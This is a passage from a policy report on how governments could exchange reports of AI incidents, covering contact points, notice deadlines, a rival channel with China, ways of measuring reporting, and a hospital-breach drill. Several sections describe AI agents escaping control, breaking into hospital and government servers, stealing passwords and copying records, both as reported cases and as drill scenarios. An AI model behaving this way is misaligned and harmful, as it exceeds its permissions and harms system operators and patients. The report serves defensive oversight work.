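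The OECD already has shared definitions and a reporting form, and the International Energy Agency is a useful precedent. OECD members set it up inside the organisation to share oil in an emergency, thirteen months after the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. France abstained and stayed out until 1992. A country that abstains from an OECD decision isn't bound by it and doesn't block it, so the US government could let an AI hub go ahead without joining. The weak point is secrecy, because few intelligence agencies would send a sensitive annex to an office that serves 38 governments.

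A treaty secretariat would take longest to set up. Governments adopted the nuclear notification convention five months after the Chernobyl accident, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed to run it. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed a new organisation and took more than four years to enter into force after opening for signature in January 1993. A treaty binds later governments until they withdraw, and even the largest member may do so, as the United States did from the World Health Organization in January 2026.

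Existing structures can share the work. National cyber response teams already have staff on duty overnight and could send incident notices directly to each other. The OECD could keep the contact list, the standard form and the statistics, but it would not relay urgent messages, because that would add delay and another point where a message could be lost. Governments would send secret annexes through Five Eyes channels or under bilateral security agreements. A memorandum among willing governments would be enough to begin, and a treaty could follow if the routine proved useful.

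### Who should belong

Leaders in a small group can speak frankly and bring in the people who have the information. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how AI executives joined the G7 leaders at the table in Évian in June 2026, while the UN's first dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva in July, convened all 193 member states. No one would describe an unpatched flaw to 193 governments, but an AI agent that escapes control can also harm countries that were not at Évian.

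Two levels of membership would resolve much of this conflict. An outer group would get warnings and incident notices, and a smaller inner group would also read the secret annexes. To join the inner group, a country would need security agreements, cleared experts and a record of keeping secrets. The outer group can be large because its messages are meant for hospitals and network owners anyway, so a leak would do limited damage.

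"Democracy" is a poor entry test for the outer group, and existing coalitions don't apply it. Five countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both the September Call and the Paris Declaration, and Bahrain is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. A simpler test would be whether a country will staff a contact day and night, acknowledge the reports it receives, require its own developers to report, and promise not to use a prompt report for commercial gain or as grounds for a ban. A country without frontier developers could meet these conditions easily. Without a clear federal reporting duty, the United States might have to join on a promise to pass on what it hears.

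Political freedom does matter for the inner group, because developers want independent courts to protect their secrets and partners will worry about a government that spies on competitors of its own companies.

The EU needs separate treatment. If it joined as a single member, with the AI Office as its only contact, the AI Office would have to pass each notice to as many as 27 national authorities. Sending each notice to the AI Office and the affected country at the same time avoids that step.

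### What to tell a rival

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the US had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Economic officials from both countries had discussed early warnings at meetings in New York, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. On September 25, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced an agreement to set up the channel.

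ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes slightly different texts from the two governments. The American text refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, and the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The difference may only be one of vocabulary, but if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems, the two sides have agreed to report different things. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

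By November 10 Bessent was still describing the channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Even so, it is odd that Washington's clearest public promise of an AI incident channel that autumn was to its main rival.

A channel with a rival is most useful for preventing either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes and gets into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might reasonably take it for an attack by the US government. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar danger in a 1971 agreement. Each had to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could risk war, but neither had to explain how its weapons worked.

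The same restraint would suit AI. A message to a rival should contain only what it needs to stop the harm or to avoid misreading it:

- an incident is under way, and nobody in the sender's government ordered it;
- which of the recipient's systems the agent may have reached;
- which internet addresses to block or passwords to cancel;
- whom to call, and when the next message will come.

Allies should share only with each other how an AI agent escaped, what else it can do and how it scored in tests, along with near misses and capability reports. Help with a biological weapon is a harder case. If a model has given someone in China detailed instructions, Chinese police are the ones who can act, so the sender should tell them who the person is and where, without repeating the instructions. Allies should hear about any incident that affects them at least as early as the rival does.

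A line like this also fails if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Regular calls about small matters would help build that habit without requiring either side to reveal secrets.

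### The procedure

Each member would name one contact who can answer at any hour. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has required this of its parties since the early 2000s, so many governments already have a suitable desk. Starting a new one is expensive because covering the 168 hours in a week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sickness, or about 100 people across 20 countries. It makes more sense to use the cyber response team's duty officer and keep someone from the AI institute on call.

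For an urgent incident, the steps would be:

1. **Within 24 hours of discovery,** the developer sends a first notice to its home government and, in parallel, to the contact in every partner country it has good reason to think the incident affects.
2. **Within two hours of receiving it,** a named person at each contact acknowledges the notice. If no acknowledgement comes, the sender telephones, and then tries a second contact.
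3. **Within 24 hours of receiving it,** the home government tells the other partners, and says so if it is leaving something out.
4. **Within 72 hours of discovery,** the developer sends a fuller report, followed by weekly updates while the incident is open.
5. **Within a month of the fuller report,** the developer sends a final one covering the cause and the repair.

The 24 hours have to start when an employee first has good reason to believe that a reportable event has happened. If they started when the company finished its assessment, as they do for governments under the International Health Regulations, a company could assess slowly and delay its report without missing the deadline. The start time will be disputed in some cases, and a regulator can settle it later from the company's internal messages.

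The first notice needs only seven fields: who is sending it and how to reach them, what happened, when it happened and when someone noticed, which systems and countries it may affect, whether it is still going on, what the recipient should do now, and when the next message will come. The sender marks each fact as confirmed, suspected or unknown. An engineer could complete the notice in half an hour. The subject line should identify the notice as urgent-tier, since OpenAI's email to Services Australia looked like an ordinary tip about a software flaw.

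Nobody should face a penalty for correcting a notice. If OpenAI had told Australia on August 12 that it did not know whether its model had taken credentials, the agency could have changed its passwords as a precaution, and a later correction would not have embarrassed anyone. This protection should not cover statements the sender knew were false or corrections it withheld.

Acknowledging receipt does more for reliability than any other step here. If each of three handovers works nine times in ten, about 73% of reports reach the operator. If a missing acknowledgement prompts one more attempt, which also works nine times in ten, each handover succeeds 99% of the time and about 97% of reports (0.99³) reach the operator. The gain applies only to messages that someone has lost or overlooked, because an official who has decided not to pass on a report can still acknowledge it promptly.

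Capability reports go only through the home government, and a little more slowly. The developer would have 24 hours and intelligence officials 72 to object to the wording of the warning, so partners would receive it within four days.

### A time budget

The table adds up the hours from discovery to the operator's first protective step, such as disconnecting a server. It assumes that each stage with a deadline above takes the full time allowed. The hours for finding the operator and for the operator's response are guesses, since nobody has published measurements.

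| Stage (hours) | 15-day company deadline, sequential | 24-hour company deadline, sequential | 24-hour company deadline, parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sends the first notice | 360 | 24 | 24 |
| Home government passes it on | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Partner's contact acknowledges it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Partner finds and warns the operator | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Operator takes its first step | 12 | 12 | 12 |
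| **Total** | **404 (about 17 days)** | **68 (about 3 days)** | **44 (under 2 days)** |

California gives developers 15 days to report in most cases. Even if governments agreed to a 24-hour deadline for notifying each other and always met it, the hospital would still wait about 17 days (404 hours). The governments' deadline accounts for only 24 of those hours, or about 6%, so the total would still be 380 hours if the home government forwarded every notice instantly. With New York's 72-hour limit for developers instead of California's, the sequential total would be just under five days.

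Parallel notice also saves little time when the company deadline is long. It saves 6% of the time with a 15-day deadline and 35% with a 24-hour one. Governments that want to focus on one reform should therefore shorten the company deadline before negotiating a faster exchange among themselves.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI used the most direct route by writing to the agency that ran the server, yet at least 33 days passed after OpenAI's discovery before the agency's staff began checking. A direct route also needs a deadline for the sender and someone on duty at all hours to receive the report. With both, the 33 days could have shrunk to less than two. The time from the break-in to the first check would then have fallen from 87 days to about 56, because a notification deadline can't shorten the weeks before OpenAI's discovery.

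These totals assume that the developer uses all the time it is allowed, and some developers will be much quicker. They also assume that the partner can find the operator in six hours. That is realistic for a government server, but finding a small company that rents space in someone else's data centre could take days.

### If the largest home government withholds

Every version of this arrangement has to account for the possibility that the United States will withhold information. Officials might do so to protect a secret or because they dislike the partner's AI laws. Partners have four ways to respond.

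If the United States withheld information, its partners would gain little leverage by doing the same, because they have less to offer. Each partner that stopped sharing would also lose the information it was getting, and American developers would still tell Washington first. Reciprocity works better in small, regular exchanges, where a partner that contributes good tests can fairly ask for the American results on the same model.

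Access to markets gives much stronger leverage, although it acts on companies and only indirectly on their government. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have an economy roughly as large as the American one. If they all required direct incident notices as a condition of selling AI services, no large developer could easily walk away. A developer would lose less by leaving only Australia, and Washington can more easily pressure a government that acts alone. Market access also fails as leverage if American law forbids the disclosure. A developer forced to choose between an Australian regulator and a US export order will obey the export order, as Anthropic did in June when it suspended its Mythos models.

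Partners can also gather their own evidence, which is reasonably good for incidents but poor for capabilities. One country's logs may not identify the developer of an attacking agent, but combined logs from Australia and Germany might, and a developer has little to gain from denying what two governments can see. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared repository. These steps would help partners judge released models without American assistance, but neither the repository nor partners' logs will show what an unreleased model can do.

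The remaining option is agreements made directly with developers, which are probably the best protection for incident reporting. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not, and OpenAI has separately promised Australia immediate notice. American officials would struggle to justify stopping a company from telling Australia that an agent is inside an Australian server, because the main facts are on that server.

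Access to models is easier to lose. When Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a group of cybersecurity companies, Senator Carignan asked Solomon in the Senate of Canada whether he had talked to the company about giving Canada and its agencies access. A country can negotiate such access, but it can also lose it at the White House's request, as British testers found in September.

Voluntary promises also cover only the companies that make them. Google, Meta and xAI are not among the Paris signatories, although models from Google and Meta broke into outside systems during the summer. A company that writes its own promise can also make it narrow. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) criticises the White House accord for letting developers define the scope of their own oversight. A partner should therefore supply the wording, using the common list of triggers, and put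 it in a contract or a licence.

To deal with secret orders, one clause would have the developer confirm in writing each month that it knows of no urgent incident in the partner's country that it has not reported. If the US government had ordered it to keep quiet, the developer could decline to sign, and the partner would know to start asking questions when no letter arrived. Some internet companies have used similar statements, called warrant canaries, to hint at secret demands for data. American courts have not settled whether the government could force a company to keep signing a false one.

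In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. Capability reporting plainly needs the United States, because most of the models are there and partners have no other good way to learn what those models can do. Incident reporting depends much less on American participation. Allies could set up the contacts, the form and the company agreements in 2027 without American officials, and let them join later.

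## Testing the arrangement and judging whether it works

The number of incident notices that allies exchange will be hard to interpret. If it rises from 40 in the first year to 80 in the second, developers may have had twice as many incidents, or they may have had the same number and reported more of them. A member that sent no notices may have had no incidents to report, or it may have hidden them.

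The total also depends on what people count. Disease surveillance in South Sudan recorded more than a million alerts but only 25 outbreaks, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. Judged by its total, a government that forwarded every alert would look like the most diligent member of the group.

How partners first learned of each incident is more useful to know. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025) reports that in 2024 the agency learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological sites and activities. It learned of some from national authorities and others from earthquake alerts or the media, but it gives a single figure for all of them. An AI arrangement should publish the breakdown by source, because the share of incidents that partners first learned about from an official notice is hard to inflate.

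Comparing serious incidents with near misses also helps. Serious incidents are harder to hide, so if they stay level while near-miss reports triple, candour or monitoring has probably improved. If both triple, dangerous events have probably become more common.

Capability reports are easier to check in one respect, because developers usually publish some safety test results when they release a model. Each time those results show that a model crossed a threshold, officials can check whether partners had a report at least a week before the release. This check misses models that are never released.

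Contact points should also record the events they decide not to pass on, and an official from another member country could read a sample of those decisions each year. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, note that earlier studies measured the time from an outbreak's start to WHO's announcement, which left it unclear how national offices decide what to notify WHO about.

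### The 7-1-7 target

Health agencies now time each stage of handling an outbreak separately, using a target called 7-1-7. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start and tell the responsible health authority within one day. It should then take no more than seven days to complete seven early actions, such as sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and warning the public.

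*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Only 11 (27%) met all three parts of the target. Later studies of Cambodia (*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection*) and Thailand (*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*) found higher rates.

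| Where and when | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–22 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Cambodia, January 2023 to July 2025 | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

Cambodia and Thailand have almost the same overall score, but Cambodia was slowest at detection and Thailand at notification. A government that saw only the overall score would not know what to fix.

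Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had caused the delays. Most obstacles to detection (25 of 41) were in clinics and communities, and the most common was that health workers did not suspect the disease. Delays in notification and response arose most often at the middle level, in districts and provinces. For AI, the equivalents would be an engineer who doesn't recognise an alert and a legal department that delays a notice.

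None of the roughly 43 Thai events in hotels, about 3% of the total, met the full target. A hotel that fears losing guests has a reason not to call the health authorities, though tourists may also leave before anyone diagnoses them.

The five-country percentages should not be read as national averages, because governments chose which events to include and officials who had handled those events supplied the dates. Bochner and several co-authors also work for Resolve to Save Lives, which promotes the target. The study is better evidence that governments can measure these delays and, by doing so, find where they occur.

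### Separate clocks for AI

An AI version could keep the same numbers:

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent's first unauthorised action | Someone able to report it has good reason to believe it happened | 7 days |
| Notice | That discovery | The affected government's contact receives the first notice | 1 day |
| Action | That notice | The operator takes a first protective step | 1 day |
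| | | The developer, governments and operator finish all seven early actions | 7 days |

The seven actions would be to stop the agent, save the logs at both ends, cancel stolen passwords, check the affected systems, search for other victims, warn developers and operators with the same weakness, and put one named person in charge of the case.

The notice clock should start when a person discovers the event, as the 24-hour reporting deadline does. The 7-1-7 studies define detection as the date when any source or system first records the event. Under that definition, OpenAI would have detected the Medicare breach on June 19, when its logs recorded it, and then taken 83 days to tell Australia. Developers should also report the date of the first automated alert, so that a long gap between alert and discovery is visible.

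The Medicare breach misses all of these time targets, but recording only "failed" would hide that more than half the delay came before OpenAI knew about it.

For a dangerous capability, the detection clock would start when the developer first runs the trained model and stop when a test reveals the danger. The notice clock would run until partners receive the warning, with a target of four days. The action clock would run until their cyber agencies issue advice.

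### Estimating what goes unreported

Timing measures cover only the incidents that somebody found. To estimate how many were missed, statisticians can use a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists mark some fish, put them back, and count how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a government channel has reports of 40 incidents from last year. Researchers searching independently find 30 incidents, 12 of which are also in the channel. The channel therefore caught 40% of the incidents the researchers found. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 100 (40 ÷ 0.4). The two lists together contain 58 different incidents (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are on neither.

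With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. It would be 133 if the lists had shared nine incidents and 80 if they had shared 15. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 65 to 130, so a small improvement from one year to the next would be weak evidence of real change.

The method also assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and that analysts can tell when an event appears on both, which is difficult if the channel removes names. Most importantly, it assumes that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other.

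That assumption fails when one list draws on the other. Suppose there were 100 incidents and the channel caught 40, but the researchers took half of their 30 from the channel's own published notices. Those 15 match automatically. Of the other 15, about six match by chance, so the overlap is 21 and the estimate falls to 40 × 30 ÷ 21, or about 57. The channel then appears to have caught 70% of incidents instead of 40%. The estimate is also too low if a developer always publishes a blog post on the day it files a report, or if famous incidents reach both lists and obscure ones reach neither.

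The estimate will instead be too high if victims who talk to journalists tend not to talk to governments, because this makes the overlap too small. And if the agent wiped the logs so that nobody could have discovered an intrusion, the method cannot count it.

Researchers could reduce these problems by checking the logs of a random sample of hospitals and public agencies, and not looking at the channel's records until they finish. They should also make separate estimates for serious and minor incidents.

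Planting incidents would be a more direct check. With a developer's consent, testers could have an agent leave its test environment and enter a dummy server in another country, without warning the staff on duty. If they did this 20 times in a year and notices arrived for nine, the reporting rate would be 45%. The testers would know how many incidents there were, though planted incidents may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

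### High scores before COVID-19

A contact point, a law and a plan in every member country would be weak evidence that the arrangement works, though governments will be tempted to judge it that way. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index used a similar approach to score 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19, while New Zealand had one of the lowest death rates among rich countries.

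Those three countries don't appear to be exceptions. Haider and colleagues found in 2020 that neither the index nor WHO's Joint External Evaluation, which combines self-assessment with a visit by outside experts, correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or how many people died. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates, although countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

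Defenders of the index replied that it measures the tools a country has, which its leaders may not use. They also argued that countries with good laboratories find more of their cases and deaths, and that rich countries have older populations. In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the index, adjusted for age and under-reporting and found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths. This reply is fairly persuasive about the average country, but it doesn't show whether a particular government will act on a warning.

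Ratings of AI preparedness have the same weakness. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators using only publicly available information, and warns readers not to treat the result as a ranking. An assessor reading public documents in August 2026 could have given Australia credit for having an address where outsiders can report security flaws, but OpenAI's email to that address sat unread in September. Members should rate each other by telephoning the contact outside working hours, for example at 3am on a Sunday.

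### What exercises have found

The IAEA runs comparable tests for nuclear emergencies through its Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, which have three levels. The first checks whether contact points receive and answer messages. In the second, countries practise particular tasks, such as completing report forms and requesting help. The third, held every three to five years, simulates a severe emergency for at least 24 hours.

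The most worrying result comes from the simplest check, which is whether contact points confirm a test message. In 2024 only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed one through the IAEA's website and other channels such as email and fax, down from 51% in 2023. Some may have read the message without confirming it, and they would probably pay more attention in a real emergency. But earlier examples here assumed that each handover works nine times in ten. At 42%, a second attempt would raise the chance of getting through to only 66% (1 − 0.58²).

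A contact that answers every test can still fail to respond in a crisis. In March 2026, during military operations in Iran, the IAEA (2026) told its governing board that it had tried to reach the country's nuclear regulator and got no response.

Morocco hosted the full exercise in November 2013, with a scenario in which a security incident spread radioactive material. The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) found that, since the exercises of 2005 and 2008, countries had become better at exchanging information, and international organisations at coordinating what they told the public. But with few exceptions, neighbouring countries still did not consult each other about protective measures. Countries that share reports about AI could easily repeat this failure by notifying each other promptly and then giving hospitals contradictory advice.

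The evaluators recommended running drills on the real emergency channels, because using substitutes leaves the real ones untested and confuses the players. They also wanted real journalists and decision-makers to take part. Turkey made its test more realistic by not telling its foreign ministry or its embassy in Morocco beforehand.

The latest full exercise, which Romania hosted in June 2025, lasted 36 hours and involved more than 75 countries and ten international organisations, according to the IAEA. Bulgaria and Moldova joined as regional partners, which may help with the old problem between neighbours. Exercises on this scale take a lot of work. Romania's 2023 exercise took 11 months to organise and involved more than 1,000 responders and workers. A Romanian official told the IAEA that the hardest part was keeping players to the agreed procedures. Organisers should sometimes let players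 depart from the script, because improvisation shows where a procedure doesn't work.

AI exercises have been smaller and mostly national. CISA ran two with AI companies in 2024 and published a playbook on sharing information in January 2025. One aim, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, was to assess what government, industry and international participants needed from each other. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a discussion exercise in which players advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an agent acting alone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another Washington simulation, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

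G7 finance ministers plan exercises on AI risks to the financial system but had not set a date by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, Sellers (2026) compares the scenarios to the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modelled for years. Australia's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) helps single organisations discuss issues such as unclear accountability and misleading AI outputs, and requires no technical knowledge. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA advised developers to run drills that include reporting and to give outside victims a way to contact them.

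There is no public record of an exercise in which a developer's warning had to travel through two governments to a foreign hospital.

### A Friday night in country B

The exercise below tests that route. Country A, where the developer is based, is eight hours behind country B. Staff know that a drill will happen within the month but not when. They use the real telephone numbers and forms, mark every message as an exercise, and work on a copy of the hospital's network. A code word stops the drill if a real emergency begins. Each player gets only the facts they would have in a real incident, and observers at each site record the times.

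| Hour, and time in B | Injected fact | Expected action | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, Friday 11pm | An agent in a security test uses a stolen password to enter a hospital's appointments server. No player is told. | Monitoring at the developer or the hospital raises an alert. | Neither has a record of the entry. |
| 2, Saturday 1am | The hospital's night technician sees an account copying files to an unknown address. | The technician disconnects the server, saves its logs and calls B's cyber team. | The technician wipes the server, or leaves a note for Monday. |
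| 3, 2am | B's duty officer learns that the address belongs to a cloud company in A, and that the commands came too fast for a person. | The officer asks A's contact whether a developer there recognises the agent. | The officer waits for proof that AI was involved. |
| 5, 4am | A's contact does not answer the message. | B telephones, then tries the second contact. | B waits for office hours in A. |
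| 7, 6am | A's contact has passed on the question, and the developer's on-call engineer finds the address in a test run. | The engineer stops the run, saves the logs and calls someone who can approve a notice. The 24-hour deadline starts. | The test continues. |
| 9, 8am | A company lawyer wants to wait until the team knows whether patient data left the hospital. | The developer sends the first notice to both governments, with patient data marked "unknown". | The notice waits, gives a false assurance or goes to an inbox for software flaws. |
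| 11, 10am | The notice lists two more stolen passwords. | B acknowledges it, and the hospital cancels the passwords. | B has the list, but nobody at the hospital is allowed to see it. |
| 14, 1pm | The logs show that the agent also tried a clinic in country C. | The developer warns C directly. | C hears from B, or from nobody. |
| 18, 5pm | A reporter calls the hospital and names the developer. | A, B and the developer give matching accounts of what is confirmed and what is unknown. | B's health minister learns of the breach from the reporter. |
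| 26, Sunday 1am | The developer finds that the agent copied 3,000 appointment records. | It sends a correction at once, and B does not treat the correction as an admission of concealment. | It saves the news for the fuller report. |
| 33, 8am | Intelligence officials in A want to keep the software flaw secret from other partners. | A tells those partners about the incident and says that it is withholding a detail. | A tells them nothing. |
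| 79, Tuesday 6am | The fuller report is due. | It explains the cause, and A asks other developers to check for the same fault. | It repeats the first notice. |

At hour 9 the developer still has 22 hours before its deadline. Observers should record whether it met the deadline and how much of the time it used, because a company that always reports in the last hour is probably treating the limit as a target.

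The organisers should then change a fact and rerun part of the exercise. Gomez and colleagues did this on paper, asking what evidence was available at each point and which variations would change the decision. In one variation, the hospital notices nothing and everything depends on the developer. In another, the developer has deleted its logs, so A can't say whose agent it was.

This exercise is a weak test of detection because the organisers tell the players what they have discovered, so detection has to be tested with planted incidents. Contact checks could run every month without warning. The full exercise could run once a year, since the IAEA's interval of three to five years is too long for a technology that changes this fast.

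### Warning signs

Any of these should prompt members to look for a cause, though most have innocent explanations too:

- Notices arrive after the press has the story.
- A contact point misses two test messages in a row.
- Victims usually find incidents before developers do.
- A large developer reports nothing for a year, not even a near miss.
- First notices almost never need correcting, which suggests that companies are waiting until they are certain.
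- Recorded discovery dates nearly always fall the day before the notice.
- Partners receive warnings on time, but nobody can say when an operator first acted on one.
- Officials renew nearly every restriction on a secret annex.
- The same faults appear in two exercises running.
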